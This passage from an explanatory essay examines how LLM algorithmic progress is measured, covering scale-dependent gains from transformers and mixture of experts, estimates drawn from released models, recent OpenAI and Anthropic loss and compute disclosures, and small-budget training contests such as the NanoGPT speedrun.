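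The ceilings also complicate the comparison, because the gain depends on the target success rate. Suppose an old method can raise a model's success rate from 20% to at most 50%, and a new one can raise it to at most 70%. Each gets halfway to its ceiling with 100 units of compute, and B is 1. To reach 45%, the old method needs 500 units and the new one 100, a gain of 5. To reach 49%, they need 2,900 and 138, a gain of 21. Above 50%, the gain is undefined because the old method can't reach the target. As with the plateaus in loss described earlier, much of this growth occurs because the old method is nearing its ceiling.

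To measure a gain function for reinforcement learning, researchers would also have to decide what to measure. Forethought argues that the main benefit is probably better performance on tasks unlike those in training, for which no agreed measure exists. The results depend on the data, pretraining and other earlier stages, so a fair experiment would have to vary or control all of them at several scales.

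## Adding up the gains, and why the baseline decides the rate

Gundlach and colleagues combined their estimates for individual innovations to see how much of the 22,000-fold gain reported by Ho and colleagues they could explain. Since the largest gains grow with compute, the combined gain depends on the training budget. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for leading models in 2023, they calculated a gain of about 3,360-fold over an LSTM. By this estimate, a developer with that budget and the methods of 2023 could match an LSTM trained with 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

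The budget is lower than "leading" suggests because it comes from a trend line through all notable models, not only the largest, as Ho notes in the Epoch AI essay. In 2020, GPT-3 used about 25 times as much compute. If the fitted lines hold at GPT-3's budget, the same sum there would be nearly three times larger.

### What goes into the total

The total gain is the product of three factors, so each factor's share is proportional to its logarithm. A 100-fold gain therefore counts for twice as much as a tenfold one.

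| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a 2017 transformer sized by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| 2020 rule to the Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Refinements and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose gains both depend on scale, make up 88% of the logarithm.

The 352 is lower than the gains given earlier for the transformer because it assumes a poor split between model size and training text. The transformers in the experiments had a good split, and the fits for those with 2017 components imply a gain of about 1,300 at this budget. Gundlach and colleagues divided that gain by 3.7 to estimate what a follower of the 2020 rule would have achieved. The Chinchilla correction multiplies the result by 3.7 again, so its size doesn't affect the total. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the correction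 would be about 2.3 and the 352 would rise to about 560, but their product would still be about 1,300.

The 2.6 is roughly the measured gain of 1.33 from refinements multiplied by the assumed twofold gain from mixture of experts. Both gains seem to grow with compute, so these figures may be too low for a budget this large. At this budget, the refinements alone could give a gain of about 2.6, and Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of at least 3.6 for mixture of experts, though for designs that came after 2023.

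The 88% share covers all progress from innovations whose gains grow with compute, including the gains they already give in tiny runs, so it is larger than the share that depended on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is about 20-fold. Moving from there to the 2023 budget multiplies it by about 170, which is 63% of the logarithm of the total gain at that budget. By these estimates, a bit under two-thirds of the gain depended on having more than 10^16 FLOP, and the rest was available for a few cents.

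### The gap to 22,000

The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. Spread over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, it comes to 2.1-fold progress a year instead of 2.5-fold.

Some of the gap probably comes from innovations that the sum leaves out, such as better datasets, with a gain of up to threefold. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a finding that a poor tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can raise training costs by 68%. Counting both in full would bring the total to about 17,000. However, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, argues that the 68% comes from an unrealistic comparison, in which a tokenizer built only from English text is used on several languages.

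The gap also matters less than it seems, because the 22,000 figure is itself uncertain. A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years means the compute needed halved about every 11 months. That is slower than Ho and colleagues' original estimate of 8.4 months but within its 95% interval.

For the same reason, a close match would have been weak support for the reconstruction. In the November 2025 version of the paper, the total was 6,930, a factor of 3.2 below the target of 22,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* found this match suspiciously good, because Gundlach and colleagues had left out several advances, including techniques that let models handle much longer texts, and some of these should have contributed to the 22,000. The current version leaves more of the 22,000 for the omitted advances to account for.

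### How far the total could move

The total fell by half between versions because the estimated gain from the LSTM to the 2017 transformer dropped from 725 to 352, while the other two factors stayed the same. Gundlach and colleagues had trained larger LSTMs for the new version, with up to 20.5 million parameters instead of 11.2 million, and tuned the learning rate at more model sizes. So a modest amount of extra data near the bottom of the compute range halved the estimate for runs about 100,000 times larger.

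The test described earlier, which made the gap between the exponents 25% narrower or wider, was anchored, meaning that it kept the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value. Gundlach and colleagues also ran an unanchored version, which changed the exponent but not the constant in front of it, so the loss at 10^16 FLOP changed too.

| Gap between the exponents | Total, anchored at 10^16 FLOP | Total, not anchored |
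|---|---|---|
| 25% narrower | 485 | 17 |
| As measured | 3,360 | 3,360 |
| 25% wider | 35,860 | 2.16 million |

The anchored range is more believable because the unanchored lines contradict the experiment. Without the anchor, the narrower gap would give the LSTM a loss of about 4.55 at 10^16 FLOP, lower than the transformer's 4.70. The actual fit gives the LSTM a loss of 5.26.

Even the anchored range is too wide to settle whether these innovations explain the 22,000-fold gain. Their combined effect is 45 times too small at the low end of the range and more than large enough at the high end. The annual rate varies much less, from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold progress a year, because 11 years of compounding turn a small difference in rate into a large difference in the total.

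Most of the measured progress still came from innovations whose gains depend on scale. If the 2.6-fold gain from refinements and mixture of experts stays fixed, the other two factors account for 85% of the logarithm of the total gain at the low end of the anchored range and 91% at the high end. Even if the total gain were only 17-fold, they would account for about 66%.

This test covers errors in the slope but not the LSTM experiment's other weaknesses. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho gives scale-dependence considerable weight but is reluctant to rely so heavily on a single paper.

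### Progress with the budget held constant

The 20-fold total gain at 10^16 FLOP works out to about 1.3-fold progress a year from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues compare progress in very small runs with Moore's law, the trend of chips doubling in power about every two years, or 32-fold in a decade. For someone training models that small, better chips would have helped more than better algorithms.

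Forethought uses figures from the paper's original version to compare progress at a growing budget with progress at a constant one. From 2017 to 2025, the total gain over the LSTM was 21,400-fold if compute grew along the historical trend, a doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, the gain was 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. The downward revision of the total hardly affects this comparison. If the 21,400 also fell by half, the 7-month doubling time would lengthen by only about two weeks.

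The gains were less steady than a doubling time suggests. Forethought points out that almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The Chinchilla correction adds almost nothing at 10^18 FLOP, so refinements and mixture of experts account for nearly everything else. A developer who already used transformers in 2017 would have gained only about threefold over the next eight years, or a doubling roughly every five years. Neither the threefold gain nor the 155-fold total includes better data.

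The 13-month doubling time also applies only to a training budget of 10^18 FLOP, which costs about $2. At a larger constant budget, the switch to transformers produced a larger efficiency gain, so the doubling time would be shorter.

### How a growing budget can look like a stream of inventions

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simple example of how larger training budgets can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. Suppose transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets. Developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then increase their budgets without improving the algorithm. Someone who measures efficiency against LSTMs would still find a further tenfold gain between 2018 and 2025, or about 39% a year.

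The gain also rises smoothly, as it would if researchers kept finding small improvements. The gain between two power laws is itself proportional to a power of compute, C^p. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth of training budgets at 4.2-fold a year, so after t years the gain has multiplied by

(4.2^t)^p = (4.2^p)^t

The gain grows exponentially over time, at a rate that depends only on the slopes and on how fast budgets grow. If p is 0.34, it grows by 63% a year, which compounds to 50-fold over eight years even with no new ideas.

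The estimates for the transformer show the same effect. Its gain over the LSTM rises from 77-fold at 2017 budgets to about 1,300-fold at the 2023 budget. This 17-fold difference comes entirely from training the same two architectures with more compute.

The gain is still real, since a developer in 2023 needed far less compute with a transformer than an LSTM would have required. But the transformer's advantage was this large because budgets had grown, so we can't assume that gains would have continued at the same pace if budgets had stopped growing.

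We have some evidence that growing budgets are not the whole explanation. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause, though better data could itself make the scaling law steeper.

### The same models, measured against different references

The rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise built in the same way. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their gain over dense transformers stays at 2x, a growth rate of 0%.

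Both rates describe the same models, measured against different baselines. The gain over the LSTM keeps growing as budgets rise, while the gain over a dense transformer stays constant because the dense transformer is assumed to need twice the compute of the mixture at every budget.

The 0% rate assumes that the gain from mixture of experts does not change with compute. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.15 to 1.26, as Krajewski and colleagues' projection and Tian and colleagues' formula imply, the gain over dense transformers would grow by 9% to 15% a year. The rate would then be exactly zero only if the baseline were the mixture-of-experts design itself.

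So a forecast of, say, threefold progress a year is incomplete without a reference algorithm and a projection of how compute will change. Someone who measures against LSTMs could keep reporting exponential progress as long as training budgets grow, even if nobody improved on the models already in use. A developer who wants to know how much cheaper training will be next year should use this year's best method as the reference.

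### Comparing each algorithm with the one before it

AI companies measure their own progress in roughly this way, according to *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems that automate AI research would speed up their own improvement even with a fixed supply of chips. In many models, whether this could happen depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. If past efficiency gains relied on growing training budgets, they would overstate what researchers could achieve once budgets stopped growing.

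Davidson estimates the size of this bias with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It uses the scaling law for its 2025 algorithms to calculate that those algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3, which Davidson rounds to 3.

This comparison counts gains from the larger budget as gains from the new algorithms. To avoid this, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. In the example, the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, so the corrected gain is 2.5.

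The bias is even smaller if the company measures progress every few months, as Davidson guesses AI companies do. The company then compares a new algorithm with its predecessor soon after its discovery, before budgets have grown much. After that, the new algorithm becomes the baseline, and any further advantage it gains over its predecessor from larger budgets no longer counts as progress.

In Davidson's example, a threefold increase in compute over a year inflates the measured gain by a third. Over three months at the same pace, compute grows only 1.3-fold, which would inflate the gain by about 7%. The bias depends on how much budgets grow between comparisons, and it can be very large over a decade.

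If the transformer is counted at its 2017 value of 77 and the other two factors stay at 3.7 and 2.6, the reconstructed total up to 2023 falls from 3,360 to about 740. That lowers the rate of progress from 2.1-fold to 1.8-fold a year, and most of the progress still comes from the single switch to the transformer in 2017.

Davidson is guessing that companies measure progress this way, and calls on them to publish the figures. Outsiders would struggle to make the correction themselves, because they would need to train a model with the company's newest algorithms on the previous year's budget.

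Even a corrected gain applies only near the training budget at which the company measured it. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts gives a 4x gain at 10^25 FLOP but only a 1.1x gain at 10^20 FLOP.

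## What estimates from released models can show

Most published rates of progress come from comparing models that developers have already released, because retraining old designs at many budgets is expensive. Researchers need to know how much compute each model's training took, how well the model performs and when it came out. Many developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders often have to estimate it. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho found that the error margins for rates estimated from released models stretch from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold progress a year.

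### Two ways to measure the trend

A fitted statistical model describes all the data with one equation. In a simple form,

capability = k·ln(C) + b

where C is training compute, k is the slope between compute and capability, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year and k stays the same, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Each year's line is then parallel to the previous year's, so a researcher who uses this equation assumes a scale-independent gain from the start. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate also came from a fitted model, with loss in place of capability.

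The alternative is to pick a level of capability and track the models that reach it with the least compute. The trend line includes each model that took less compute than every earlier model at that level, and its slope gives the yearly fall in compute. This method needs no assumption about k and gives each capability level its own rate. Averaging these rates into one figure only makes sense if they are similar.

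Each line also passes through very few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. A line through only those two models would show progress of about 240 million-fold (5^12) a year.

### Sixfold progress on a combined benchmark scale

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its statistical model assigns each AI model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value. The expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

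To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, the researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in the same family share their algorithms and data, so the differences between them mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Better methods added 0.297 units a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

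This result is very sensitive to k. A lower k means that better methods account for more of the yearly improvement and that each unit of improvement is equivalent to more compute. The table shows how much the estimate changes with the slope and the method.

| How the researchers estimated progress | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope of three LLaMA families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
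| Slope of LLaMA 2 only | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Slope of LLaMA 3.1 only | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |
| One slope through all models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Cheapest models at each capability level | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it. The rate it implies is well above the central estimates in earlier work, including Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (November 2025). Fitting one slope to all the models causes the opposite problem. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the effect of compute measured by this slope includes some of the benefit of better methods.

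### Catching up with an existing capability

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the least training compute needed to reach a given capability level fell among models from 2023 to 2025. It uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell about 60-fold a year in a weighted average across capability levels, and 16-fold a year at the median level.

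These figures measure catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability after a developer first reaches it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the capability is achievable and can train on text written by the first model to reach it. The figures also include post-training, the stages of training after a model has learned to predict text. The 2024 estimate of about threefold leaves post-training out.

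The table lists all the capability levels that count towards the weighted average.

| Index score | Fall in compute per year | Models on the line | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16-fold | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 |
| 10 | 70-fold | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 |
| 15 | 11-fold | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| 20 | 9-fold | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| 25 | 210-fold | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 |
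| 30 | 17-fold | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 |
| 35 | 26-fold | 5 | January to September 2025 |
| 40 | 17-fold | 6 | January to September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000-fold | 6 | February to September 2025 |

One commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the results. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for weaker methods with huge amounts of compute, which would make any later model look like a breakthrough. Scher reran the analysis without those two models and got a weighted average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. The commenter agreed that the objection was wrong.

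The weighted average of 57-fold progress a year depends heavily on one capability level, a score of 45, where six models from a seven-month period suggest 30,000-fold progress a year. Without that level, the average falls to about 25-fold. The median of 16-fold hardly changes, so it is the safer figure.

Even the median may overstate how fast the training compute needed for a given score is falling. Developers of later models may have tuned them more closely to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also reach high scores partly by using more compute each time they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Scher also had no good compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute. Including it could have made the line less steep.

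Scher's own forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay, which also includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho tests this guess against two models released almost six years apart, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. At tenfold a year, their efficiency should differ by a factor of about a million, which seems too much for the visible changes in their design to explain. Ho suspects better data accounts for much of the difference.

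A simpler comparison gives a lower rate. The open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, the set of exam questions mentioned earlier. Ho converts the difference in scores into algorithmic progress of two- to fivefold a year.

### Developers with more compute may also have better methods

Fitted models have a further weakness if they assume that all developers use equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this assumption can bias Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. If developers with more compute also tend to have better methods, the model attributes some of those methods' effect to compute.

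A hypothetical example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that methods become three times as efficient each year and leading developers' compute grows fourfold. Suppose also that, in any given year, a developer with ten times the compute of another has methods that are twice as efficient. The larger developer then has 20 times the effective compute, so on a logarithmic scale, compute appears to have 30% more effect than it does. The fitted model therefore attributes too much of the yearly improvement to growing compute and estimates progress in methods at 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold.

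The bias can also go the other way. A company with few chips may work harder on efficiency, while one with many can tolerate wasted compute. If companies with ten times the compute use methods half as efficient, the same calculation gives progress of 8.7-fold a year.

According to Ho, the true growth rate could be as little as one-ninth of the 2024 estimate. The compute needed for a given level of performance would then halve about every six years instead of every eight months, an efficiency gain of only 1.1-fold a year. Ho says this could be "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

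Methods can differ a lot between developers. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment drafted mostly with an AI model, compares three model families on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, needed roughly ten times as much compute as DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, to reach the same scores. At threefold progress a year, they should have needed about a ninth as much. One benchmark is weak evidence, but here the gap between developers was larger than two years of progress at the headline rate.

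*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates k within a single model family, which avoids most of this bias in the slope. But it still compares different companies' models to find the yearly change in b. If a company with unusually good methods releases its first leading model, the company's whole advantage counts as progress made that year.

### Whether the data could reveal a change in slope

The main equation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that progress is equally fast at 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. The study's numbers show why the researchers could not test this assumption.

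Suppose that progress were threefold a year at 10^21 FLOP and sixfold at 10^25. With k at 0.168, better methods would add 0.18 units of capability a year at the smaller budget and 0.30 at the larger one. To produce that difference of 0.12 units, k would have to rise by only about 0.013 a year. But the estimates of k for the three LLaMA families, all from one company, vary much more than that, from 0.12 to 0.20. LLaMA 3.1, the newest of the three, has the lowest k, the opposite of what we would expect if newer methods helped large runs more.

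The researchers also measured the yearly rise in capability directly, by comparing models trained with nearly equal compute. If newer methods helped large runs more, the rise should be bigger at larger budgets. They found a rise of 1.6 units a year at about 10^23 FLOP, 0.3 around 10^24, 0.2 at 3 × 10^25 and 1.2 above 3 × 10^26. The rise follows no steady pattern as budgets grow, and random variation between models is much larger than the 0.12 units in the example. All of these budgets are also at or above the top of the small range.

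Scher's estimates for different capability levels offer another possible test. If gains grow with scale, the training compute needed to reach a given score should fall faster for high scores than for low ones. Apart from the extreme result at a score of 45, the rates don't rise clearly with the score. But the trend lines for low scores mostly cover more than two years and those for high scores less than one, so any difference in rates could come from the period instead of the scale.

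More models alone wouldn't fix this, because different developers train the small and large ones. If developers with large budgets also have better methods, capability would appear to rise steeply with compute even if every method helped equally at every scale. Researchers would need families of models from several different years, with each family trained using the same methods at widely separated budgets.

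Both datasets also miss the most important cases of scale-dependence. The main analyses start in 2023, when almost all leading language models were already transformers. A better dataset from this period could show whether the gains from recent methods depend on scale, but not how the transformer's gain over the LSTM grew with scale.

### The faster fall in OpenAI's loss

In late 2026, two of the largest AI companies published data that outsiders had not been able to collect. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's log-perplexity (the loss defined earlier) for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining only. Pachocki also proposed that developers use log-perplexity in shared safety standards.

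In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI had measured every model on the same held-out data from its own codebase.

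A faster fall in loss is not enough to determine how fast training efficiency improved. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Converting that drop into compute requires the scaling exponent and the irreducible loss for OpenAI's code. With an assumed exponent of 0.1, the drop is equivalent to 17 times the compute if the irreducible loss is 0.3, but about 750 times if it is 0.6. Any actual growth in training budgets accounts for part of that total.

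Bigger budgets may have contributed much to the acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use compute that was already available. If so, the steep fall is partly catch-up, and a line fitted to less than a year of it would overstate the long-term rate.

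The earlier, slow period is also hard to interpret. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, TheZvi (2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the later model was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

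Part of the flat stretch could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and critics worry that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is equally good. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out dataset was small.

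Whether there was an acceleration depends on the choice of measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, shows no comparable break in the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the measures disagree because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that predicts text better may not benefit as much from writing a long chain of reasoning.

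### Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic's disclosure is more informative about compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve of the company's pretraining loss, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

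IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports similar statements from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that some models used far less than 10^26 FLOP. Such overestimates matter for the studies above because a fitted model or a line through the lowest-compute models depends on accurate compute figures. If outsiders overestimate compute more for the newest models than for older ones, they will underestimate progress.

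According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the limit of 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the word "most" allows for the largest Claude models to exceed it. Even for the others, an upper limit doesn't show how much budgets grew. If one model used 10^25 FLOP and its successor 9 × 10^25, both would be below the limit despite a ninefold increase. The evidence that compute grew little therefore comes mainly from the judgement of the causes by Kaplan and McCandlish, who have access to the underlying figures. Ho reached a similar view of the field in early 2026.

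If they are right, recent progress must come mainly from new algorithms, better data or better post-training, rather than from older innovations that become more valuable as budgets grow. This weakens the suggestion that scaling up a few old ideas explains most measured progress, at least for Anthropic's recent models.

Finding those improvements may still take a lot of compute, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The training compute of a released model doesn't include the compute used for the experiments that led to it.

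None of this directly measures progress at small training budgets. At the lower H100 rental price given earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $190 million and use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest run that counts as small here. A gain measured at only one scale may not hold at others, so even a large improvement in Anthropic's runs could be much smaller, or absent, in a run of 10^20 FLOP.

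## Measured progress at small training budgets

Small training runs use so little compute that researchers can train models with old and new methods side by side, instead of inferring progress from released models. One experiment compares seven years of published methods this way. Two public contests also record how quickly people can train a model comparable to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Most of these measurements show required compute falling by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year, well below the headline rate.

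### Seven years of recipes and datasets

Patel and Han, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, chose one open model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which contains web pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is drawn from a far larger web crawl and more carefully filtered.

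They trained combinations of these at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, so the largest runs would cost about $19 each. At each budget, they varied the model size to find the best split between parameters and text. They tuned the peak learning rate for most recipes and kept the tokenizer, context length and batch size fixed.

Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They found the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or dataset matched an older one. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

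The gains from recipes and data seemed nearly independent. Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold progress in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

However, Patel and Han got a lower figure when they compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with the 2025 recipe and data. They found progress of 1.57-fold a year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65. That compounds to about 15-fold over six years, a third of the product.

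Dependence on scale could explain part of the gap. Better data alone cuts the required budget from 10^19 to about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. The better recipe then has to cut it by only another factor of 1.25 to reach a 15-fold total. If recipes help less at the smaller budget, the two separate gains can't simply be multiplied. Noise may also contribute. For example, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored worse than GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, despite a lower loss on one of the datasets.

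The 3.7-fold gain from recipes is larger than Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest. Their fits for transformers with old and new components imply a roughly twofold gain at this budget. Neither figure includes the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, since GPT-2 was already a transformer.

It is unclear whether the 12-fold gain from data would grow or shrink in larger runs. Filtering may matter less, as described earlier, but dataset size matters more. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, but a run of 10^23 FLOP needs about 580 billion, so a developer would have to repeat OpenWebText more than 60 times.

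### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. That run took 45 minutes. Contestants can change almost anything except the stream of training and test tokens, so the contest excludes gains from better data or tokenizers.

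According to METR (2026), 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds in June, 35 times as fast as the original run. At the lower H100 rental price given earlier, the cost of a run fell from about $16 to 47 cents.

Over the two years of the contest, this amounts to 5.7-fold progress a year, about twice the headline rate. But contestants spent much of that time catching up with published research. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0-fold to adapted ideas and only 1.6-fold to ideas invented in the contest.

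The record time for the NanoGPT speedrun fell by a factor of 15 in the first eight months, to just under three minutes. It then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. From February 2025 to June 2026, the record fell by a factor of 2.3, or a factor of 1.9 per year.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach, who led the scale-dependence experiments, instead spreads the contest's gains over the years since GPT-2. Gundlach estimates that the FLOP needed fell 1.61-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 28-fold in total. The estimate assumes that, apart from the data, Karpathy's 2024 training method was about as efficient as OpenAI's 2019 method.

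### Fewer operations or faster ones

A record can improve because training needs fewer operations or because the chips perform them faster. Most of the speedrun's gains came from reducing the number of operations. According to the project's record history, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, the training text shrank from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion by early 2025, a 14-fold reduction, while the training time fell 15-fold.

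Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that using the chips more efficiently sped up training only about 1.1-fold over the whole contest. Some records did come from such gains. For example, upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. But the original code was already highly optimised, which left less room for such savings.

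Faster execution may have mattered more before the contest. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate that training on fixed hardware became 707 times as fast between GPT-2 and the 2026 records. Whitfill estimates that the FLOP required fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, which implies that faster execution contributed a roughly 20-fold speedup since 2019. Gundlach's estimate of the gain from faster execution between 2019 and 2024 is only a little over twofold, though the prices and training details behind it could be wrong by a factor of four.

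### Matching the largest GPT-2 for $73

The harder target in Karpathy's nanochat project is to beat the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters) on an average of 22 benchmarks. Contestants can also change the training data. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's original run cost $43,000 and reports beating the model with a $73 run that took three hours on eight H100s. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. The latest entry on the leaderboard, as described by RepoPilot, took 1.65 hours and is dated 14 March 2026. At the same rental price, that run would cost about $40.

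Cheaper and faster hardware accounts for a large part of this drop. The $73 run used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, according to Mintlify's documentation for nanochat. GPT-2's training compute is uncertain because OpenAI didn't report how many times the model went through its training text. The figures Gundlach cites imply that it was between 9 × 10^20 and 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

The FLOP needed therefore fell about 21- to 44-fold, or 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year. The rest of the saving came from each dollar buying 13 to 28 times as many useful operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar breakdown as a rough guess: 5-fold from learning algorithms, 8-fold from data, 6-fold from hardware prices and 2.5-fold from better use of the hardware.

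Better data can still produce large gains. Switching to a newer dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix, cut training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, according to the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat*.

The original GPT-2 also used its training data inefficiently. Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original on the common-sense test HellaSwag after training on fewer than 10 billion tokens. The original may have used 100 billion, a tenfold difference. For the largest GPT-2, the difference was only three- to fourfold.

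Adding the tenfold saving to the speedrun's gains raises Gundlach's estimate of yearly progress from 1.61-fold to about 2.2-fold. But much of this saving came from no longer repeating a small dataset many times, and Gundlach suspects that better text alone gave only a two- to fourfold saving.

### Whether the records carry over to larger runs

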